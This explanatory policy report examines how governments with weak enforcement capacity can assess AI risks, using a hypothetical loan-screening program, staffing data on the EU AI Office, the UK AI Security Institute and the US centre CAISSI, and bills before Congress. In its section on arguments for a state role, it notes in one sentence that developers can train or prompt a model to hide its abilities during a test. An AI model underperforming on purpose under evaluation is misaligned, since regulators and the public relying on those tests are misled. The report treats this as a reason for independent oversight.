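# Government-led AI risk assessment where enforcement capacity is weak

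## What government-led risk assessment is and why capacity limits it

In government-led AI risk assessment, a public body, rather than the developer alone, decides what to examine in an AI system, how to examine it, and what to do about the results. Governments have long assessed medicines and aircraft in a similar way. Most have less experience with AI, and they have few qualified staff, small budgets and little power to compel compliance.

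The European Union's AI Act, which covers AI across all sectors, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, as quoted by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur (the federal regulator for telecoms and other networks). An assessor therefore has to estimate how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be.

### A loan-screening system, from filing to complaint

A hypothetical example makes the stages easier to tell apart. A small firm sells lenders a program that reads a loan application and the applicant's bank statements, then returns "approve" or "refuse" with a short reason. The firm rents the AI model that does the reading from a company abroad. It is a general-purpose model, meaning it can do many different tasks and be built into many products.

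The firm files a description with the banking regulator before it sells anything, stating what the program is for, which model it uses and what tests the firm ran. The regulator then carries out a pre-deployment evaluation, which is testing or review of a system before its release or first use. An examiner feeds the program 1,000 pairs of made-up applications. The two applications in each pair show the same income, debts and history, and differ only in the language of the bank statements. The program approves 61% of the majority-language applications and 60% of the others, and the regulator allows its release.

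Four months later the company abroad updates its model. Nobody at the lender changes anything, but the approval rate for minority-language applicants with the same finances drops to 48%. If 10,000 such people apply each month, the new version refuses 1,200 whom the old one would have approved. Post-market monitoring, which means collecting evidence about a system after its release and acting on it, is meant to catch such changes. The EU's Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, makes the provider, the firm that places the system on the market, responsible for collecting the evidence. A market surveillance authority, a public body that checks products already on sale, can order their correction or withdrawal. One of the Act's reasons for monitoring, in the passage that the AI Act Explorer reprints, is that some systems keep learning after release, but the loan program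 changed through an update even though it does not learn.

Then a refused applicant complains. If the refusals break anti-discrimination law, they may count as a serious incident, meaning a harm or malfunction grave enough that the law requires a report. The EU's list covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. Enforcement starts at this point, and the regulator can order the lender to stop using the program, order the firm to repair it, and fine either of them. But it has no obvious power over the company whose update caused the problem.

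### Who does the assessing

Somebody has to run those 1,000 pairs, but it doesn't have to be the regulator. The table gives rough estimates of the staff time needed by a regulator that receives 100 such filings a year. It uses invented figures: half a day to read a filing or an audit report, 15 days for a full examination, and 5 days for a back-check, which repeats part of an auditor's work to see whether the report was true. Where the regulator samples cases, it samples ten a year.

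| Who assesses | Regulator's work per year | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | 50 days | Any flaw the developer does not look for, or finds and leaves out |
| The developer, with government spot checks | 200 days | Flaws in the 90 filings that nobody re-examines |
| Outside auditors, with back-checks | 100 days, plus the work of licensing auditors | Leniency towards a client who may hire the auditor again |
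| The state itself | 1,550 days, or about seven full-time examiners | The state's own errors, and its criteria if it keeps them secret |

Self-assessment is a mainstream choice. Under the EU AI Act's rules on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, most listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, go through "internal control", in which the provider checks its own system without an outside body. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes a similar approach in banking. Under the Basel II capital rules, international banks disclosed their internal risk models and demonstrated compliance, but regulators lacked the skill to judge whether the models did what the banks claimed. The consequences became visible in the 2008 financial crisis.

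Spot checks depend heavily on enforcement. Suppose a developer saves *G* by skipping its tests. The regulator examines its filing with probability *p*, an examination exposes the omission with probability *q*, and the fine is *F*. On average, cheating costs more than it saves only if *p* × *q* × *F* is greater than *G*. If the regulator examines 10 of every 100 filings and each examination has an even chance of exposing an omission, the fine has to exceed 20 times the saving, and the regulator has to be able to collect it.

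An outside auditor's incentives depend on who selects it. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared auditor types in *Public vs Private Bodies* and found that auditors chosen by the firm they audit usually have an incentive to be lenient so that they win the next contract. Auditors appointed by a public body have more reason to do the work well, though public tendering is slow. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that testing organisations have the same incentive to be lenient when they depend on AI companies for business.

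The state is the most independent of the four assessors and the least flexible. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US might need hundreds of staff to audit the most advanced models. State assessment can also be opaque. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary government preview of new models above a classified threshold. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises this arrangement because outsiders cannot see the criteria.

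Governments can also mix these arrangements. Stein and colleagues split audits into three jobs (developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it) and examined who does each in nine high-risk regimes, mostly American. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the state only judges the auditors. Public involvement tended to be higher where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were poorly understood, checking was expensive or the information was sensitive. It was harder to sustain where there were many products to check. The study did not measure whether any regime worked, so it describes what states do without showing which arrangement catches the most faults.

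Still, the pattern is awkward for a poorly staffed government. The loan program is one of many, and an examiner can test it from outside with standard methods, so private auditors or spot checks would probably be enough. The foreign model it runs on scores high on nearly every factor that favors state involvement, but it is also the part the government is least able to examine.

### Testing without power, and power without testing

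Evaluation capacity is the staff, tools, computing power and access needed to find out what a system does. Enforcement capacity is the legal powers, staff and money needed to make a firm change its conduct. A state can have plenty of one and little of the other, although people often treat them as a single "regulatory capacity".

Britain is the clearest case of a government that tests AI models without enforcement power. Its AI Security Institute is an AI safety institute, a public technical body that tests models and develops test methods. Its roughly 100 employees have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They pass the results to the companies, which try to fix the problems, but cooperation is voluntary. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, concluded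 that this voluntary arrangement leaves a gap between identifying risks and preventing them, and called for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

In January 2026, by contrast, three governments could act without a laboratory because the harm was in plain view. Users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, were generating undressed images of women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the service, and India ordered xAI to make changes and report on them within 72 hours (Fortune, 2026). xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers that same week, but it was under pressure from several governments at once, and no single order explains the change.

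According to a report that APSN (2026) reposted, Indonesia restored access to Grok after X, the platform that carries it, committed in writing to specific improvements, and a ministry official said the ministry would keep verifying them. Business Today (2026) reported that the ministry also threatened to suspend the service again if it found further violations. Verifying the improvements is harder than suspending access, because the ministry must evaluate whether the safeguards hold against people trying to get round them. A ministry that cannot do this has to wait for another scandal to learn that a safeguard has failed.

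Giving a testing body legal powers could make companies less willing to cooperate with it. RUSI reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. The Office can still demand access by law. If a small country's institute gained the same powers on paper, companies might stop volunteering access, and the institute might be unable to make them comply.

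### Arguments for and against a state role

The loan program illustrates the argument from harm to third parties. The lender is the customer, but refused applicants bear the program's mistakes, and the developer loses nothing when the program turns away a sound borrower. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues make the good point in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that ordinary law sometimes addresses such harms better than AI law does. For example, a banking regulator with anti-discrimination powers could investigate the refusals without any AI regime. They were also sceptical about catastrophic misuse, arguing that the models of 2023 might add little to what a would-be bioterrorist could find in a library. That doubt is now harder to justify, at least for cyberattacks. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the British institute warned in its 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude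 Mythos that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

The state also has reason to step in because developers know which tests their systems failed and outsiders do not. Disclosure rules would reveal this information, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that they don't help an overseer who cannot process what it receives, and that this gap widens as systems improve. Basel II supports this argument. It is a reason not to collect paperwork without the staff to read it, but the case for competent examiners still holds.

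Companies also have a conflict of interest, because they gain from a flattering result, especially if regulators will rely on it. Thurnherr and colleagues note that developers can train or prompt a model to hide abilities during a test. They also concede that much of the expertise and data is inside the companies. Splitting the audit partly addresses this, since the company supplies the access and the engineers while someone else designs the test and judges the answer.

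Government testing can be fast. The British institute published its Mythos evaluation within a week of getting access. But testing slows down when two examiners have to do the work of seven, and slowness is the most common complaint about government-led assessment, because models improve month by month while laws take years.

Lack of expertise is a more serious objection. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which deals with policing, argues that general-purpose AI has no agreed criteria or established method of evaluation, so a rule requiring expert review calls on "expertise that does not yet exist". Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, likewise found that many risks had no available test. Governments also struggle to hire the experts who do exist, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes EU bodies and member states competing for the same few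 specialists. The policing paper accepts that expert evaluation makes sense for narrow, purpose-built systems, and the loan program's task is narrow even if its underlying model is not. For frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time, the lack of established tests also hampers the developer's own assessors, so it is hardly a reason to leave assessment to them.

Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the firms it supervises or the politicians above it. RUSI worries that without shared standards, each company will make its own deal with Washington, and early government access will become a commercial advantage for the favoured firm. Published legal criteria, like those behind the AI Office's powers, are the best available safeguard, since outsiders can at least see when an official departs from them.

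Finally, Reuel and colleagues and Guha and colleagues both warn that approval and registration rules can entrench large companies at the expense of small firms. A bank can wait six months for a 15-day examination, but the small firm that makes the loan program might not survive the delay. Exemptions and free public test sets help. Placing the heaviest duties on the few developers of frontier models also helps and saves a regulator's scarce resources, though Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cautions that this works only while there are few such developers.

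More staff and money would weaken the objections about speed, expertise and small firms. They would do little to prevent regulatory capture, and companies may have more to gain from capturing a larger agency.

### When the models come from abroad

A country with many AI firms and users but few regulators can reach the lender and the maker of the loan program. It may not be able to reach the developer of the underlying model, and access to that model can end suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone until the controls ended on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey. A lender relying on either model would have lost its screening for almost three weeks, a risk that testing the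 program's answers would not have revealed.

Early access is also scarce. CEPA reports that the British institute was the only non-American body to assess the safety of Mythos before release. Other governments can join joint tests, but this may not teach them to test alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies the roles of all ten members of the international network of safety institutes in its three published exercises. Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but no document shows it running a model, and it has no documented computing power of its own. Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap", which more resources on the same terms would not close. Canada has no documented model runs either, so poverty does not fully explain the gap. The records do not show whether either country chose its role.

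In the exercise on AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no Indian institution belonged to the network to check the Telugu and Hindi scores. A regulator that relies on a foreign safety score may find that it doesn't apply to the languages used in its own country.

Such a country has some leverage. It can block a service, as Indonesia did, though its own users then lose access. It can require local firms to test what they build on top of foreign models. It can also favour open-weight models, whose files anyone may download and examine. RUSI expects the US restrictions to push more countries that way. A government can test these models without anyone's permission, but it cannot recall every copy if the tests go badly.

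### The order of the work

A government that wants to assess AI risks has to choose a body to do it, set that body's powers, and staff and fund it. The body needs a way of sorting systems by risk, so that the loan program and a recipe chatbot do not each get 15 days of an examiner's time. It can then test the most capable models before release and decide how far to trust outside auditors and other countries' results for whatever it cannot test itself. After release, it monitors the systems and takes enforcement action on the problems it finds. India, Brazil, South Korea, Vietnam, Kenya and Nigeria have begun to work through these tasks.

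## Choosing the body that assesses and the powers it holds

A government can give the job of receiving the loan program's filing to a new AI regulator, its existing banking regulator, a technical institute, or a few officials in a ministry or the head of government's office. The choice affects how many people the state must hire, how soon they can start and who can put pressure on them.

The table compares the options for a small country that receives 100 filings a year. Examining every filing would occupy about seven examiners. The staff figures are rough guesses, except the 100 for the British institute.

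| Design | Staff needed | Speed | Independence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI regulator | 15 to 20: seven examiners plus lawyers, a registry and managers | Slow to set up, because it needs a law and a budget | High, if the law fixes its budget and its head's term | It exists in a bill or a statute but has few staff |
| Sector regulators with a coordinating centre | One person in each of five regulators, plus four testers at the centre | Quick, because the powers already exist | As good as each regulator's own | Some systems belong to no sector |
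| Safety institute without powers | 5 to 10 for ordinary applications; Britain has about 100 for frontier models | Quick, because it needs no statute | Fair, but it depends on companies for access | Nobody has to act on its findings |
| Unit in a ministry or the head of government's office | 3 to 5 | Quickest | Low | Its results follow political needs, or its work stops when the government changes |

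### One regulator or several

A single AI regulator gives firms one place to file and the public one place to complain, and it can spot a fault that appears in both lending and hiring systems. But a government with weak capacity has to pass a law, find a budget, recruit specialists and write rules before the regulator examines anything, and the new body starts with no working relationship with the firms it supervises.

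Existing regulators already have a relationship with the firms they oversee, and this matters a lot. Financial firms, for example, are already on the regulator's register and used to answering its questions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined five documents on AI in finance, none of them a statute. Four of them supplied 15 of the study's 55 recommendations from bodies with enforcement powers. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's AI guidance risks its licence, whatever the guidance's formal status.

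However, a sector regulator's existing rules were written for other problems. Suppose lenders must report data breaches, service outages and suspicious transactions. When the foreign update makes the loan program refuse more minority-language applicants, lenders do not have to report it. The regulator has to add a new reporting trigger, such as an unexplained change in approval rates.

Splitting a small staff among regulators also means that one resignation could end a sector's AI work. Seven examiners spread over five regulators average 1.4 each. Placing four testers at a shared centre and one specialist in each regulator takes nine people, two more than before, but testing continues when somebody leaves.

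The centre can also keep the combined record of incidents. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction that had created a body for this purpose. Without one, three regulators may each see only a minor problem when an update to a foreign model damages lending, hiring and insurance decisions at once.

Britain is the best-known example of governing AI through existing regulators. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) describe how the government asked regulators to apply five common principles, including safety and fairness, within their existing powers. They note that this works only if the regulators have enough authority and resources and interpret the principles consistently.

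A government with fewer than about ten specialists would probably do best to start with sector regulators and a small centre, since the regulators can use powers that already exist. This doesn't help where the sector regulator is weak, or where there isn't one, as is the case in many countries for software that screens job applicants. A safety institute could serve as the centre if a regulator has a duty to respond to its findings. A unit in the prime minister's office is useful for drafting the law and getting ministries to cooperate, but it is a poor place to base examiners permanently.

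### The powers to decide on

Whichever body it chooses, the government has to decide what that body may do:

- Demand documents. The firm hands over its test results, its incident records and the name of the model it uses. The firm does most of the work.
- Obtain access to the model. The body can then run its own tests instead of trusting the firm's, but this takes skilled staff, and a foreign developer may refuse.
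- Publish. Lenders, courts, journalists and regulators in other countries can use the findings, and outsiders can check the body's work.
- Order changes. The body then has to verify the repair, which is the harder part, as Indonesia's dealings with Grok showed.
- Block release, or suspend a system already in use.
- Fine. This deters only if the body detects violations often enough and can collect the money.

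The power to block releases can overwhelm a small body. Two examiners working at the pace assumed above can fully examine about 28 of the 100 filings in a year. If the law forbids a release until the regulator approves it, about 72 firms will be waiting at the end of the first year, when the next 100 filings join the queue. If the law allows a release whenever the regulator has not objected within 30 days, releases can continue, but most systems will go out unexamined. Prior approval is therefore realistic only for a short list of dangerous uses.

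Suspension uses staff time only when something has gone wrong. It can also be applied to the lender, which has a licence and an office in the country, even when the model's developer has neither. A small body should push hardest for this power and the powers to demand documents and to publish. It can leave access to models until it has testers, and the power to fine if another authority can already impose fines.

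The power to demand documents is easy to overlook because many rules already require firms to assess their risks. Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions they examined required anyone to share the result with a named authority. Most other assessments stay with the organisation that wrote them. A government could fix this with one sentence in a law or licence condition.

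Public purchasing gives a government some of the same leverage without a new law. Under Japan's June 2026 procurement guideline, companies that sell generative AI to the government must pass checks before release and again after a major update. If a state-owned bank had bought the loan program on those terms, the update would have triggered a new test. The terms would still not cover private lenders.

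### What twenty jurisdictions have built

Schwab and colleagues studied places that, like most countries, have no frontier developer. Their sample is the EU plus nineteen others, including India, Brazil, South Korea, Kenya and Nigeria, but not Vietnam. They estimate that no company based in these places had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations by 30 July 2026. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere build general-purpose models, but not above that threshold. The researchers chose the sample for regional spread and for the languages they could read, so it does not represent the whole world.

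Five researchers searched official texts in June and July 2026 and used an eight-step test to decide whether each instrument (a law, guideline, strategy or bill) dealt with general-purpose AI. They extracted every provision from those that passed on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating or verifying systems, prohibiting uses and detecting violations, and reporting serious incidents. They coded each provision for its legal force, who had to comply and what followed if they didn't. When a completed search found nothing on a subject, they recorded that as a finding. An AI model helped with 471 of the 587 records. The researchers checked each of its proposals against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

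A review found 101 instruments containing 382 provisions, 85 of them (22%) in binding law. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions had none. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation were binding, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, required a model's developer to do anything.

The instruments named 144 public bodies with some role in AI. Of these, 53 were ministries or departments and 33 were sector regulators, and nearly four in five of the bodies existed before they took on AI work. Schwab and colleagues classed only nine as dedicated AI regulators, and five of those nine, in Britain, Canada, Germany, India and Australia, are technical institutes without enforcement powers. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

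Schwab and colleagues conclude that assessment bodies outside the EU lack authority rather than capability. Their data support the claim about authority but not the one about capability, because they recorded each body's legal powers but not its staff, budget or technical skill. They therefore cannot tell whether a body could use new powers if it got them. A government with two examiners would need more than a change of mandate.

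The 22% figure is a share of the rules aimed at general-purpose AI, not of all the law that applies to AI. A banking regulator's ordinary power to punish discrimination could stop the loan program, but it would not appear in the count. South Africa has no provisions in the study, yet its courts and regulators still have their general powers. Formal status can also understate the pressure on firms. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

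The method also makes some places look stronger than they are. The researchers generally made one record per section of an instrument, so a long document with many weak sections counts for more than a short strict one. They drew their four subjects and definitions partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU's coverage looks so complete. They also left out defence and national security, where some relevant rules are secret.

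### National authorities in the EU

EU member states also relied mostly on bodies they already had. Many missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming their national authorities, including at least one market surveillance authority. Italy named its existing digital and cybersecurity agencies in a law passed that September, and Germany was still preparing the law to appoint the Bundesnetzagentur at the deadline. Ireland divided the work among fifteen existing authorities. Spain is an exception because it decided in 2023, before the Act was final, to create a dedicated AI supervision agency.

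The choice between these designs matters less for lenders, because the Act by default makes the national financial supervisor responsible for high-risk AI used in regulated financial services. A bank using the loan program would therefore usually answer to an office it already knows. A recruitment company has no such obvious supervisor, so a government's delay in appointing one can leave job applicants with nowhere to complain under the Act. The EU has since postponed several duties on high-risk systems, which gives the slower governments more time.

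### Should these countries govern models at all?

Anton Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that countries without frontier developers should mostly stop trying to control how others build models, and calls for a pivot "from global governance to national interests". As Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument, the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile, and international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. That leaves these countries to focus on deployment, meaning how their own people and firms use the models. Leicht's later essay, *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, argues that the countries that will never have frontier AI should worry most about its effects.

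Schwab and colleagues reply that these governments already focus largely on deployment. Most of the provisions they found apply to deployers, public buyers, online platforms and supervised firms, and they see this as a deliberate choice rather than a failed attempt to regulate developers. This answers the charge that such governments are wasting their effort, but it doesn't establish whether deployment rules are enough.

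Powers over users are sometimes not enough. The developer's choice of training data and safety measures largely determines whether a model will produce sexual images of children, and a regulator that can only reach users has to wait for the images to appear. The loan program has a milder version of this problem, because an update made abroad changed its approval rates.

Still, Leicht is right that a small body should spend most of its time on the companies that use a model, such as the lender, rather than on its developer. The body can require the lender to repeat its tests after every model update, and it can stop the lender from using a version that fails. It has no comparable power over the developer. It mainly needs the developer to give notice when the model changes, and the lender can require that in its contract.

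### Independence: the US centre

The United States has the frontier developers that these countries lack, but its testing body has problems familiar to poorer governments. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit, evaluates advanced models. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name uses President Trump's preferred term, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a September order to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

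CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. It hired a director in April 2026, and the government fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since.

Control has been moving towards the White House. Around April, the Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials, the president's science and technology adviser and the national cyber director, to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to the same two men. A White House official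 attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

There is a reasonable case for the move. A body with $10 million and no permanent head could benefit from a powerful backer, and some observers told the Associated Press that the centre might gain prominence and money. Decisions about AI were already shifting to the White House. In October Trump formed a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The centre's test results would have little influence if they never reached these people.

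Critics fear that officials will alter or bury findings to please the technology industry, though no public evidence shows that they have. But CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders have lost the easiest way to check. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, before news of the staff move, and nobody has shown that White House supervision caused CAISSI to stop publishing. Still, the two changes together are worse than either alone. A body close to the president can keep some credibility if it publishes its methods and results, as the US road safety agency does with its crash tests.

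The Commerce Department was never a neutral home either, because its job includes promoting American business. A government that wants independent examiners has to protect them by law, with a fixed term for the director, a separate budget and a duty to publish results, except for dangerous details, by a set date. These protections cost little and matter more in a small agency, where replacing one person can change the whole body.

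### Proposals in Congress for a stronger regulator

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for a body with much more power, none of them yet law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The news site Transformer describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government stop the release of dangerous models.

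The regulator's workload would depend on which bill passed. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator would have to keep up with every release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

A power to block models would fix the British institute's main weakness, its reliance on companies' goodwill. It would also make the regulator's independence more important. An official who can delay a release worth billions of dollars can favour one company or punish another, and placing the regulator in the Commerce Department leaves it under a secretary whom the president can dismiss. An agency of CAISI's present size would struggle to examine models quickly enough to justify the delays. Congress would have to provide staff and legal protection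 along with the power.

### Scoring a design for capacity

A government can check its plans for such weaknesses before it passes a law. Prabhakar and colleagues offer 25 criteria for judging a country's AI policies, one of which is institutional capacity and authority. An assessor asks whether the responsible body has a clear mandate, suitable authority, staff and expertise, and stable funding, and separately whether it is independent and can coordinate with other bodies. Scores run from 1 (absent) through 2 (vague), 3 (partial) and 4 (clear) to 5 (fully specified). If the documents don't settle a question, the assessor marks it "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1, so that a regulator with a secret budget isn't treated as having no budget.

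The table applies Prabhakar and colleagues' questions about capacity to CAISSI and to an imaginary banking regulator with two AI examiners, a levy on lenders and a head whom the government cannot dismiss at will. Prabhakar and colleagues have not scored any country themselves. The scores here are rough, and CAISSI's rely on press reports where a proper assessment would use official documents.

| Question | CAISSI | Banking regulator with a small AI unit |
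|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 4: evaluates advanced models | 3: covers lenders, but not the models they rent |
| Authority | 2: companies take part voluntarily | 4: can inspect, suspend and fine lenders |
| Staff and expertise | 3: specialists, but departures and no permanent head | 2: two examiners who cannot yet test a model |
| Funding | 3: $10 million a year, small for the task | 4: a levy fixed by law |
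| Independence | 2: informal White House supervision | 4: a protected head |
| Coordination | 3: a role in federal testing, but friction between departments | 3: an agreement with other regulators, but no joint procedure |
| Average | 2.8 | 3.3 |

The banking regulator scores best overall, but it cannot test the model the loan program is built on. CAISSI can test a model but cannot make anyone fix it. A government should look first at the lowest score in each column, because an average can hide a fatal weakness. The banking regulator needs to hire or borrow testers, while CAISSI needs legal authority and protection from interference.

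These differences are even harder to see in the full framework. Its five categories have equal weight, and institutional capacity is one of six criteria in its category, so it contributes a thirtieth of the total. The half-point gap between the two bodies would change a country's overall score by less than 0.02. Prabhakar and colleagues sensibly advise readers to start with the separate results and treat the total with caution.

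They also warn that their method gives too much weight to what governments write down. An informal instruction to report to the White House may leave no public record. An assessor working only from official texts could reasonably give CAISSI a 4 for independence, which would raise its average to 3.2 and miss the change that worries its critics. Interviewing current and former staff would be a better test, as would checking when the body last published a result that embarrassed the government or a large company.

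## Staffing and funding the assessors

The imaginary banking regulator scored lowest on staff because its two examiners could not test a model. It needs people who can, but not a full-time employee for every skill an assessment requires.

### Which skills to keep and which to borrow

Examining the loan program takes several kinds of knowledge. A model tester builds the 1,000 pairs of applications, runs them and works out whether a gap in approvals could be due to chance. Someone who knows consumer credit judges whether a refusal had a legitimate reason. A lawyer drafts the demand for the firm's test records so that it survives a challenge, and an investigator questions the firm's staff and compares their answers with the logs. A procurement officer buys computing time and outside help. To examine an advanced general-purpose model, the team would also need scientists who can tell whether an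 answer about a pathogen or malware is dangerous.

A regulator should employ its testers permanently, because without testers on staff it cannot judge the quality of a contractor's report. Bank supervisors were in roughly this position under Basel II. Most sector regulators already have lawyers and investigators, who can learn what is new about AI. The finance ministry can lend a procurement officer. Scientists are best hired by the day, since even a national institute may need a virologist for only a few weeks a year.

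Several authorities can also share experts. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the EU has appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists, who serve two-year terms and advise both the AI Office and the national authorities. A small member state can therefore consult experts it could not employ itself, and neighbouring countries outside the EU could set up a similar panel. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila, points out that panels are quick and cheap to create. But a panel that meets a few times a year will not run the 1,000 pairs, governments can ignore its advice, and industry can dominate its membership. An earlier EU expert group on AI had only four ethicists among its 52 members, and one participant complained of the group's "extreme industrial weight".

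### How many people the existing bodies have

The EU AI Office had more than 140 staff earlier in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. These numbers come from a Commission reply to the European Parliament, reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Reports often give the Office's strength as 36 people, but in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), that figure covers only the unit that evaluates models. This is almost certainly the same unit as the safety unit, and the small gap may come from departures or different ways of counting.

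A second unit handles regulation and compliance. The two units together had 71 people in late July 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts to open in them during 2027. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described 38 additional people who would begin monitoring AI companies. These are probably the same posts, and if so, they should not count towards the Office's staff on the day its powers began.

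The request for 160 staff by 2030, made in an open letter by eight think tanks and dozens of experts, has caused similar confusion. The Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) wrongly treats 36 as the EU-wide total that the letter wanted to expand. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended the same number by the same year, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the report meant staff who supervise general-purpose models. The letter probably meant the same people, so the fairest comparison is with the 71, some of whom presumably spend time on other parts of the Act. The supervisory staff would then have to grow to a little over twice its present size, and the posts planned for 2027 would cover almost half the increase.

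| What the figure covers | People | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Whole EU AI Office | More than 140 | 2026, before its powers began |
| Its AI safety unit | 36 to just over 40 | 2026 |
| Safety unit plus compliance unit | 71 | July 2026 |
| Extra posts planned for those two units | About 40 | During 2027 |
| Recommended for supervising general-purpose models | At least 160 | By 2030 |
| Whole UK AI Security Institute | About 250 | August 2025 |
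| Its technical staff | About 90 | August 2025 |

The EU AI Office has grown more slowly than planned. In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would start work that June with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Some months later Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85, of whom around 30 were working on the AI Act. The Office also promotes research and innovation, so its total headcount was a poor measure of its capacity for assessment.

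The British figures come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Based on these figures, The Star's count of roughly 100 employees appears to be close to the number of technical staff and to leave out most of the others. Transformer also reports that the British institute began with £100 million, more than double the EU Office's €46.5 million. CAISSI, the American centre formerly called CAISI, has $10 million a year, compared with roughly $80 million for the British institute. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads and computing (a guess), the American centre could afford 40 people at most.

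### Why posts stay empty

Pay is the obvious problem in hiring assessors. In 2025, the EU Office advertised jobs paying between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the Office's salaries would be considered good in almost any other sector.

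No public body comes close to matching the AI companies, but some hire much faster than others. Within three months of its founding, the British institute had recruited people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier developers, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. After more than 100 days, the EU Office had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's job closed in December 2024. The European Commission's August 2026 notice, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the adviser.

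Ordinary recruitment at the Office takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The Office loses the best candidates first because they have the most offers.

Nationality rules shrink the pool further. The EU Office can hire only EU citizens and is under political pressure to balance 27 nationalities, while the British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. A small country has more to gain from relaxing this rule, since it may have only a few dozen qualified citizens, many of whom may work abroad. Requiring security clearance for every post also shrinks the pool. Someone who tests the loan program does not need to see state secrets, so the agency can limit clearance to the few jobs that involve classified material.

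Short contracts make it harder for an agency to keep the people it hires. A tester on a two-year contract has to start looking for another job in the second year, probably at one of the companies under examination. Public bodies also lose staff to each other. At least two people left the EU Office for the British institute in 2025. National authorities are probably worse placed than either to keep staff. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical staff to better-paying companies, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter.

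### Remedies and the conflicts they bring

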